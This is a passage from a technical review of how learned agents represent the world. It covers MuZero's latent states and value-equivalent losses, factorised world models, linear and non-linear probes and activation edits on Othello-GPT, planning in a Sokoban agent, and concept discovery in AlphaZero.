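| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

The learned policy normally saves time by directing the search towards good moves. In MuZero, it also kept the search among actions the agent often took, where the model was more accurate. Jinke He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to compute values and policies, and less by simulating the environment.

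Evidence from board games is more favourable to the model. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave a trained MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still matched a search that used the real rules. In Atari games, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. The Go result shows that the model can support deep planning. But the learned policy and values guided that search, so the result doesn't show that the model is accurate for moves a good player would never consider.

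It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from MuZero's loss. Any model tends to be less accurate on data unlike its training data, and He and colleagues did not run the same tests on a model that predicts observations. In Cart Pole, the rewards contain very little information. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up, so a model that always predicted 1 would evaluate a skilled agent's policy almost perfectly. It would fail only on sequences that let the pole fall, which a skilled agent rarely tries.

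### Pictures of the latent states

We can't infer what the latent states contain from poor reward predictions. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined them directly in MountainCar, where the true state is the car's position and velocity. They gave MuZero a latent state of four numbers and projected it into three dimensions. The two-dimensional space of positions and velocities appeared as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. The agent had recovered most of the state space, although no loss trained it to do so.

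The stretching followed the states' values, with low-value states at one end of the sheet and high-value states at the other, even if they had nearly the same position and velocity. de Vries and colleagues interpret this as evidence that MuZero groups states by how quickly the car can get from one to another, and so has learned essential parts of the dynamics. But MountainCar has one starting area and one goal, so states the car can move between quickly also have similar values. A network that only sorted states by value could produce a similar picture. It is also unsurprising that the latent state preserved position and velocity, because they were the network's only inputs and it had room for both. The result is good evidence that MuZero represents the current state, but weaker evidence that it has learned a world model.

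The study also found a mismatch between MuZero's encoding function, h, and its dynamics function, g. The researchers encoded each real state of a successful run with h, then encoded only the first state and used g to predict the rest. The two paths described the same run but moved through different regions of the latent space. The prediction function, f, can learn to use states from both regions, so the loss doesn't force the paths to match. A researcher who learned to interpret the encoded states could therefore misread the predicted ones, which are the ones that matter for planning.

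In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero agents on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, each with an added decoder that reconstructs the observation from the latent state. In the board games, the decoded boards were accurate for familiar positions and stayed clear for a few predicted moves, but were blurred after 20. In the Atari games, the images deteriorated much more once the model went beyond the five steps it was trained to predict, especially for small moving objects.

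In Gomoku, MuZero's search sometimes continues past the end of a game or places a stone on an occupied point. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred, but the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves after the game had ended. The model's internal representation retained information about who had won, which the training loss required, even after most of the information about the board was gone.

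Unlike in ordinary MuZero, the decoder's loss also trained these agents' latent states. In Breakout, the decoded images were mostly wrong when this loss had a weight of 15 or less, and much better when the weight was 25 or more. The agents' scores showed no clear trend as the weight changed. A MuZero agent can evidently play about equally well whether or not its latent states yield clear images, so the clear images are weak evidence of what MuZero keeps when it is trained without the decoder's loss. But a weak decoder loss also trains the decoder less well, so the bad images don't prove that the information was missing.

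In Breakout, the decoder usually failed to draw the ball, even for the current screen. The ball takes up only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out barely affects the reconstruction loss. Yet the agent averaged about 359 points, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball's position.

### When predicting values is enough

Despite these results, predicting values can sometimes recover the dynamics completely. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of MuZero's method. In the systems it studies, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus random noise, and the agent sees only noisy measurements. Each step has a cost (a negative reward) that depends on the squares of the state and action. The learner predicts the total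 cost over several steps and never has to predict a measurement.

With enough data from random actions, this learner finds a state representation and dynamics good enough for nearly optimal control. The gap to the optimal controller shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps of data. The method succeeds partly because every part of the state must eventually affect the cost, so the learner cannot safely ignore any of it. The actions must also be able to push the system in every direction, and because they are random, the data do not depend on a policy that avoids some states. The assumption that the system is linear also helps considerably, because it rules out most of the false models that would otherwise fit the data.

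Even then, the learner recovers the state only up to a change of coordinates that leaves the costs the same. Suppose the state is a single number x, the cost is x², and the next state is 0.5x + u, where u is the action. The next cost is (0.5x + u)². A model that predicts −0.5x − u gives the same cost but gets the sign of the next state wrong. Tian and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment and correct it by adding a step that matches predicted states to encoded ones. Predicting costs several steps ahead can also solve the problem, because a second action would then push the false state in the wrong direction. MuZero predicts several steps ahead, but its functions are not linear, which may be why its encoded and predicted states can still separate, as they did in MountainCar.

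Randomness causes a different problem. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that MuZero's value loss can prefer a false model if the model makes random predictions. Suppose that being in x is worth 1, being in y is worth 0, and action a leads to x with probability 0.7. The model predicts x with probability q. The loss draws one state from the model and one from the environment, and takes the squared difference between their values. This is 1 if the states differ and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is

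0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q.

The true model, with q = 0.7, has a loss of 0.42. A model in which a always leads to x has a loss of 0.3, so training favours the false model. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by subtracting the variance of the model's own value predictions, which is q(1 − q) here. This lowers the true model's loss to 0.21 and leaves the false model's at 0.3. In small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where transitions were almost deterministic.

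The original MuZero avoids this problem because its dynamics function always returns a single latent state. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, such a model can perfectly predict the average value one step ahead, even in a random environment. In the example, the model needs only a latent state with a value of 0.7. That state corresponds to neither x nor y, and an observer can infer the probability from it only if they already know the values of x and y. An agent's model can therefore be perfect for its purpose without separately describing what might happen.

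### Asking the model for more

The obvious way to make a model retain more information is to train it to predict more. Tian and colleagues distinguish three kinds of objective. Reconstruction trains the latent state to reproduce the observation, so the state retains information about the environment whether or not the task needs it. The Dreamer agents, which learn their policies from imagined experience, use this approach. An inverse model uses states at different times to predict which action the agent took, so it favours information about whatever the agent can influence, again regardless of the task. Predicting costs or values retains the information that matters to the task.

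A broader objective also gives the network more to learn from at each step, since an image contains thousands of numbers and a reward is a single number that is often zero. Tian and colleagues find that learning from costs alone requires more data than learning from measurements, as standard methods do, especially when the system has many dimensions. However, their method does not require the learner to model the measurements.

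Developers of newer MuZero-style agents often add a loss that compares the latent state predicted by g with the encoding of the real next state. This helps the model learn meaningful transitions before the value estimates are accurate. When Voelcker and colleagues trained agents to control a simulated humanoid, they needed such a loss to get more than trivial performance. But this loss can conflict with learning accurate values. If the next state is random, the best single prediction under the loss is the average of the possible encodings, and the value of that average equals the average value only if the value function is linear in the encoding.

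Reconstruction has the opposite weakness, because it weights every pixel equally. A model might use much of its capacity to represent moving clouds behind a robot and still lose something as small as the ball in Breakout. A wider objective keeps more knowledge, but in a network of limited size some of that knowledge displaces what the agent needs. This is why value-equivalent models did better than next-state models in the small-model experiments of Grimm and colleagues.

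*Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) reduces the waste by using the policy's gradients to find which parts of an image affect the agent's choices, then concentrating the model on predicting those parts well. This method copes with distractions better than earlier ones. But it makes the agent's knowledge harder to separate from its purpose, because what the model learns now depends directly on how the agent acts.

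### Sorting the latent state into parts

*Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the full reconstruction but groups the latent variables by whether the agent's actions directly affect them and whether they affect present or future rewards.

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The driver controls it | Speed, position and direction | Music and air conditioning |
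| The driver does not control it | Surrounding vehicles and weather | Distant scenery |

Earlier methods made simpler divisions. Task Informed Abstractions separated variables only by whether they matter to the reward, and Iso-Dream only by whether the agent controls them. Denoised MDP used both distinctions but based the policy only on variables that are both controllable and relevant to the reward. Liu and colleagues object that a driver also has to respond to other cars and the weather, which the driver can't control. They also reject the assumption that the groups of variables change independently, because when one driver cuts in, the others have to decide whether to give way.

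The IFactor model has a separate transition function for each group of variables. The variables that affect the reward depend only on their own previous values and, if the agent controls them, on its action. The other variables may depend on everything. The model learns to reconstruct both the observation and the reward, and extra terms in the training objective push information about future rewards into the two groups that affect the reward. The policy uses only those two groups.

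Liu and colleagues prove that the four groups are identifiable under two main assumptions. The latent variables, together with any other influences on the return, must be fully recoverable from the observation and future rewards, and the relationship between them must be varied enough, which excludes linear relationships. The guarantee applies only to whole groups. The model can separate the car's own motion from the traffic, but it may mix the speed, position and direction that make up that motion in any reversible way, so someone would still have to find which combination represents speed. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered the true groups accurately.

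IFactor reconstructs the whole observation, so it keeps knowledge that the current task doesn't use. It also groups that knowledge separately, so the policy can ignore it. This avoids part of the trade-off, although the model still uses capacity to represent the scenery. But the grouping depends on the reward. If the driver's goal changed from arriving quickly to keeping the passengers comfortable, the air conditioning would move into the first group, even though cars and air conditioners would work as before. The policy would then need variables it had ignored, but the model would already contain them.

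## Probes and interventions: whether a state is stored and whether it is used

A training objective can encourage a network to keep a piece of knowledge, but researchers still have to check whether it did. A successful probe is evidence that the information is present and recoverable, and intervening on the activations can show whether the network uses it.

The best-studied example of both methods is Othello-GPT, a small language model from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT learns to predict the next move from only the list of squares played so far, without being given the board or the rules.

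The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The researchers also tried removing every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the training data. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow outside a window. The crow hears the moves of many games but never sees the board, and if it one day started calling out legal moves, one would suspect that it was keeping track of the board.

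### Fitting a linear probe

To test whether Othello-GPT keeps track of a square such as E6, a researcher first runs the network on many games and saves the 512 activations at one layer after each move. An ordinary Othello program replays the games and labels each set of activations with the true content of E6, which is black, white or empty. The researcher fits the probe on 80% of these examples and measures its errors on the remaining 20%. A linear probe calculates

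p(label | x) = softmax(Wx),

where x is the list of activations and W holds 512 weights for each label. The product Wx gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer. The table gives the error rates at whichever layer worked best.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
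|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The non-linear probe recovered almost the whole board from the network trained on random games. The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so the researchers concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

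### How a good score can mislead

A probe may compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network's activations. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes an extreme case in which a powerful probe extracts the list of moves from the activations and works out the board from them. Its score would then reflect how well the probe had learned the rules of Othello, not whether the network had computed the board. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople because a probe's results depend on its own ability as well as on the representations it is given.

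Even a simple probe can succeed because the property follows trivially from the input. Discs never leave an Othello board, so a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves. Finding the empty squares in the network's activations shows very little. This also helps explain why probes on the untrained network do better than always guessing "empty", which has a 47% error rate. Random weights scramble the list of moves but preserve some of the information in it, which makes an untrained network a useful baseline.

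Finally, the network may store a property without using it, and no probe score can rule this out. With 512 activations to combine, a linear probe can often find some combination that tracks a simple property, but that correlation may be a side effect of another calculation.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect probes that do the work themselves. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives an example for probes that identify parts of speech. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabels the whole text so that every occurrence of "walk", for instance, has the same random label. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The selectivity of a probe is

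selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of only five points, so its high score may come mostly from memorisation. Barez and colleagues explain that low selectivity leaves open whether the property is present. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes identified parts of speech about as accurately as more complex probes and were more selective.

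A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

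Control tasks can also give misleading results. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe learned random labels with 74% accuracy, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation contributes nothing to learning random labels. If a representation clearly preserves each word's identity, memorising a label for each word is easier, so a high control score may partly reflect the network as well as the probe.

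### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited it. Suppose E6 holds a white disc. The researchers run the network up to a chosen layer and calculate how far the probe's output is from an edited board B′, which has a black disc on E6. They then adjust the activations to reduce this error L:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

The step size α controls the size of each adjustment. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed. After several adjustments, the probe classifies E6 as black. The researchers then run the network's next layer and repeat the edit there, because information from before the edit can otherwise restore the white disc.

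The test compares the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. It counts both the legal moves the network misses and the illegal moves it includes, so each wrong prediction adds two errors. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the new board without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that legal play could never produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had seen no games leading to these boards, so it must have been calculating legal moves from the edited representation.

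Nanda still had a reservation about the method, because gradient descent through a non-linear probe is a powerful way to change activations and can push a network far from its normal operation. A simpler edit would be more convincing, but making one required knowing how the network encoded the board.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda found a neuron in Othello-GPT that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, but only on odd-numbered moves. On even-numbered moves, it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than the disc's colour.

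In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", which raised the accuracy of a linear probe from about 75% to 99.6%.

A little algebra explains why the first linear probe failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then

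c = m × t,

where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but cannot multiply them together. It can still recognise empty squares. About 47% of squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colours at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time, close to the error rates of the original linear probes. A non-linear probe can calculate the product, and Nanda suspects that the original one did. If so, its low error rate was good evidence that the network knew the board, but part of the decoding took place in the probe.

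With the right labels, researchers can edit the network's representation of the board by adding a multiple of a single direction to the activations. Nanda and colleagues' edits left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour, about as few as the gradient method, and 0.02 when they erased a disc. They usually had to edit several layers, perhaps because later layers still use information from before the edit or undo it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear edits at certain layers change the predicted move, and that the network seems to develop and use its representation of the board about halfway through its layers.

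The "mine" and "theirs" encoding is well suited to predicting moves because the same calculation of legal moves can work for both players. It loses no information, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert it back to black and white. But a researcher who looks only for the categories people use could conclude that the knowledge is missing or unnecessarily complicated. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

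The network's knowledge of the board becomes less complete late in the game. From about the 30th move, it often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the full board right, and the probe's accuracy falls towards the end. By then few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough to predict the legal moves. Editing the network's stored board in the second half of games still worked, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to use the board together with some shortcuts, and to store it less accurately when predictions depend on it less.

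These probes recover the current state but not the rules for how it changes. However, because Othello-GPT takes a list of moves as input, a researcher can add any legal move to the list and read off the next board. The network and the probe together therefore predict the effects of actions, as a world model does. The network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, and editing this information changes its predictions. These results don't show that the network computes the board after each possible move. It can identify legal moves by checking only whether each move would flip at least one disc, without working out the whole resulting board.

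*MetaOthello* (2026) studies the rules of the game by changing them. It trains similar networks on four versions, some on one version and others on a mixture of two. If the same moves have different effects in the two versions, a network trained on both has to infer which rules apply.

### When does a representation count?

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn these methods into criteria. Their definition of a world model requires only a representation of the current state, and they leave the effects of actions to future work.

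Let w be the true state of the world and α(w) the input it produces. Split the network at some layer into a first part f₁, which produces the activations, and a second part f₂, which produces the output. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as the position of the discs, and g a simple function such as a linear probe. The activations contain this description if

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

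Reading the activations with g gives the same answer as looking at the world. If g could be arbitrarily complex, it could compute the answer itself, so the researcher has to decide in advance which functions count as simple.

Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. The representation is "learned" if no equally simple function gives the same description directly from the input, and "emergent" if none gives it from the output. For example, a network trained to classify the sentiment of a text has to represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent.

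Information found inside a network may already be present in its input. Statistics about which words appear together include a rough linear model of geography, so a language model whose activations contain a map of the world may not have worked that map out itself. Similarly, if a system's state consists of n numbers and changes smoothly, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single measurement are generally enough to reconstruct the state. If the network receives such readings as input, finding the full state inside it does not show that the network worked it out. Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights can help determine whether training made the difference.

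The representation also has to affect the output. In the strictest version, the description g(z) determines the whole output, where z stands for the activations. A weaker version requires this only for some aspect h of the output:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)),

where φ₂ calculates that aspect from the description alone. The computation then factors through the representation, because once we know g(z), the rest of z makes no difference to this aspect of the output. One example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the review was positive. When researchers fixed the neuron at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive text. The neuron controlled the sentiment without determining each character.

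Othello-GPT's representation of disc colours largely meets these criteria. It is learned, because working out the colours requires a non-linear function of the moves, though the representation of empty squares is not. The colour representation is also emergent, because different boards can have the same legal moves, so predicting those moves perfectly would not determine the board. The interventions show that this representation affects the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that the network also uses fragile rules of thumb, so the board representation explains only part of its behaviour.

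### Does an intervention assume what it should show?

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens and colleagues object that testing for a world model by intervention risks circular reasoning. The test succeeds only if the agent responds sensibly to the edited state, and assuming it will amounts to assuming that it performs well when its environment changes. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent that adapts to enough such changes must already have a causal world model.

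The Othello experiments tested whether the network would respond consistently to an edit, which avoids the problem of assuming that it would. After researchers edited the network's representation of the board, its predictions in most cases matched the legal moves on the edited board. They could instead have kept matching the original board or become random, so this result is evidence that the network uses the representation.

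The objection is stronger when an intervention fails. The network may not use the information, or the edit may have missed a second copy of it or damaged something else. A researcher who keeps changing the edit until it works, confident that the network must have a world model, would be reasoning in a circle. Richens and colleagues also point out that with supervised probes it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both. Control tasks and simple probes reduce this ambiguity.

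### A network trained on expert games

Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games and tested it on the rest. Although the players in these games chose their moves to win, this network represented the board less accurately than the one trained on random games. The best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game network. The championship network's top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

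One explanation, based on value equivalence, is that strong play does not depend on every detail of the board, so a network trained to play well can discard some of them. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, a perfect player would only have to learn to press it. Similarly, chess endgame tables list perfect moves without any general account of how the game works.

This argument applies to agents trained until their play is nearly perfect. The championship network only predicted people's moves, including their mistakes, and was far from perfect. Some evidence also suggests that it used more of the board than the network trained on random games. The researchers edited each square in turn and measured how much this reduced the probability of the predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move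 legal, whereas many other squares also mattered in the championship network, as one would expect if it were predicting strategy.

The amount of data is a more likely explanation, since the network trained on random games had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from. Expert games also cover a narrower range of positions, and some legal moves rarely appear in them. Learning strategy may have used capacity that the network trained on expert games would otherwise have devoted to the board. Othello-GPT could have learned the correct rules and still predicted illegal moves, because it has to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. If it gets one disc wrong, an illegal move can look legal.

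Researchers could test these explanations by training a network on about 112,000 random games, to match the number of expert games used. If its representation of the board were as poor as that of the network trained on expert games, the quantity of data would explain the difference. They could also train a network on 20 million games generated by a strong Othello program. If that network still had a poorer representation, expert play itself would probably be responsible. The original paper includes neither comparison, so its results are weak evidence that learning to play well removes knowledge of the board.

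### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Othello-GPT predicts moves but has no goal in the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions on an agent whose goal is to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Unlike MuZero, it has no separate model for predicting the results of its actions.

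Bush and colleagues used probes to look for the agent's plans. For each square, the probes predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They found that the agent forms these plans internally before acting, and that they could steer it by altering the plans. The agent therefore uses the plans to choose its actions, rather than merely representing them as a by-product of its choices.

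A planned path for a box combines knowledge of the environment with intention. Suppose the agent plans to push a box to the right, towards a target. The plan reflects both the rule that a push from the left moves a box to the right and the agent's decision to push it that way. If the target were on the left, the plan would change but the rules would not. Like the successor representation, the plan concerns what happens under the agent's own policy. A researcher who reads it learns where the box is likely to go, but not where it would go if the agent did something else.

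Finding plans is still indirect evidence that the agent knows something about the environment's dynamics, because a workable plan must account for walls and how boxes move. To separate this knowledge from the agent's intentions, researchers could move the targets while keeping the walls and boxes fixed, and see which parts of the representation stay the same. They could also edit an impossible push into a plan and check whether the agent corrects it.

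### Does the network use its knowledge on new tasks?

A network may use a piece of knowledge for its training task but not for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by fine-tuning a trained network, which means training it a little further, on a new task with only a few examples. The way the network generalises from them is called its inductive bias. If it has learned a particular description of the world, its guesses should follow that description.

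Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, whose planets moved according to Newton's laws. The network predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples, but it predicted the rest poorly.

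In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and some of the formulas did not include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

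The comparison is not entirely fair, because the orbit network may have had little information about the masses, while the comparison model received them directly. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on its mass. This difference in information does not easily explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong, since the network had the positions. A likelier explanation is that the network could predict orbits without a concept of force. Kepler accurately predicted the planets' paths as ellipses before Newton explained them.

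Vafa and colleagues applied a similar test to Othello. For each of many sets of random labels, they assigned every board a 0 or 1, fine-tuned networks on a small number of labelled games, and examined the networks' predictions for other games. A network that generalises according to the board should give the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different predictions when the boards differ. The test scores each of these on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer (the type of network used for Othello-GPT) trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

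Training on Othello made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards, apparently because it grouped together boards with the same legal moves. The researchers found this pattern in all five types of network they tested. When they fine-tuned one network to output the full board, the board it produced was often wrong in places but still had exactly the right legal moves. The networks that did better on the random-label test also tended to learn other board tasks better, such as predicting which player had more discs.

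These results do not contradict the evidence from probes and interventions. Nanda and colleagues fitted their probe on games from a set of 3.5 million, and their edits showed that Othello-GPT uses the board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested which distinctions a network carries over to a new task from few examples. A network can represent the whole board and still generalise mainly by legal moves, because its training rewarded those. Poor generalisation is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is missing, and a successful probe gives little reason to expect the network to apply that knowledge to other tasks.

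## Extracting concepts from chess networks

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from a list of moves. A chess network such as AlphaZero's receives the board as input, and an ordinary program supplies the rules, so we would learn little from finding the board or the rules inside the network. But AlphaZero plays better than any human, and chess players would like to know what it has learned.

### What AlphaZero has to learn

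AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search program, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe. The network takes a position s and returns two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The two outputs come from separate heads on top of shared layers.

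The search works like MuZero's. It uses both outputs, favouring moves that have a high probability, lead to positions with high values, or have had few visits. The search is very selective. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the conventional chess program it defeated.

AlphaZero starts with random weights and learns by playing against itself. Training reduces the loss

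(z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a,

where z is the final result of the game and π_a is the share of the search's visits that went to move a. (A further term keeps the weights small.) The first part trains v to predict the result, and the second trains p to match the search.

AlphaZero's network doesn't have to predict the next position, because the search program generates the position after each move and scores finished games. The rules of chess fit into a short program, so recovering them from AlphaZero would teach us nothing new. "Chess knowledge" therefore has to mean something that follows from the rules but is hard to work out, such as which attacks succeed. The rules determine the result of every position under perfect play, but the calculation is far too long to carry out. Most of what AlphaZero learns is a way to estimate that result without the full calculation, and both of its outputs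 concern winning.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for concepts that chess players already use. They took positions from 100,000 human games, calculated each concept with an ordinary program, and trained linear probes to predict it from the network's activations. The concepts included parts of Stockfish's evaluation and 116 others they programmed themselves. They trained separate probes for each layer and for many points in AlphaZero's training, and used the raw input and the untrained network as baselines.

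Many concepts were hard to recover until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, the probes' accuracy rose quickly over roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levelled off. These concepts differ in how much they depend on the aim of the game.

| Concept | What a program needs to calculate it |
|---|---|
| The player is in check | The position and the rules |
| One of the player's pawns is pinned to the king | The position and the rules |
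| The opponent could checkmate in one move | The position, the rules and a search one move ahead |
| Material score | The number of each type of piece and how much each is worth |
| King safety | Features of the position and how much each matters for winning |
| Total score | All the features in the evaluation and their weights |

If the aim of chess were to get checkmated, the answers to the first three questions would stay the same for any position, but the material, safety and total scores would need new weights. Stockfish's developers set the existing weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. A probe for king safety therefore tests whether AlphaZero's activations contain a particular human judgement about what is good in chess.

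McGrath and colleagues also used piece counts to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation:

v ≈ tanh(w · d + b),

where d lists the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, w holds a weight for each type of piece, and b is a constant. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values that chess books give, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Anyone can count the queens on the board, but the nine is a judgement. It summarises how much an extra queen improves the expected result.

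A similar analysis of broader concepts found that material and space were related to AlphaZero's evaluation by 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after 32,000. Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order of learning. The version from 16,000 steps misjudged material and lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps, which underestimated attacks on its king.

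AlphaZero's move probabilities are a less reliable guide to chess. In a common opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two replies that strong players consider about equally good. When researchers trained AlphaZero four times, two of the networks gave one reply a probability of at least 86%, and the other two gave the other reply at least 89%. Someone who studied only one network might conclude that one reply was much better. These preferences are part of each network's policy, but they mostly reflect chance differences between training runs.

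Human concepts can also become harder to recover in later layers. After 100,000 training steps, McGrath and colleagues' probes predicted the material score less accurately from AlphaZero's later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report a similar pattern in another strong chess network, where accuracy fell from as much as 85% in early layers to 50–65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations. A simpler explanation is that the later layers compute the move and discard some of the information used to reach it. McGrath and colleagues allow for both possibilities.

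### Contrasting good and bad plans

Probes of this kind can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted to find concepts that people did not have. They started with positions in which two AlphaZero versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, since these positions were likely to involve ideas the program had learned late in training.

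For each position, they compared the line of play that the search considered best with a worse one. Let z_t⁺ be the network's activations after t moves of the better line, and z_t⁻ the activations after t moves of the worse line. The researchers looked for a concept vector c such that

c · z_t⁺ ≥ c · z_t⁻ for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line. If c represented the activity of a player's pieces, for example, the better line would keep them at least as active as the worse line at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which usually leaves most of them at zero. (In practice, the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would satisfy it as written.) Further comparisons with worse lines that branch off later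 narrow the choice.

The researchers searched for concepts in the last layer of the shared body and a layer in the policy head. In both layers, positions from AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than positions from human games. In the shared layer, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games.

Most of the resulting vectors were not useful, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept each vector represented. For this they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in less than a fifth of the concept's example positions. They trained it on some of the examples to match the final version's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

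The researchers then tested each vector for novelty by reconstructing it from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

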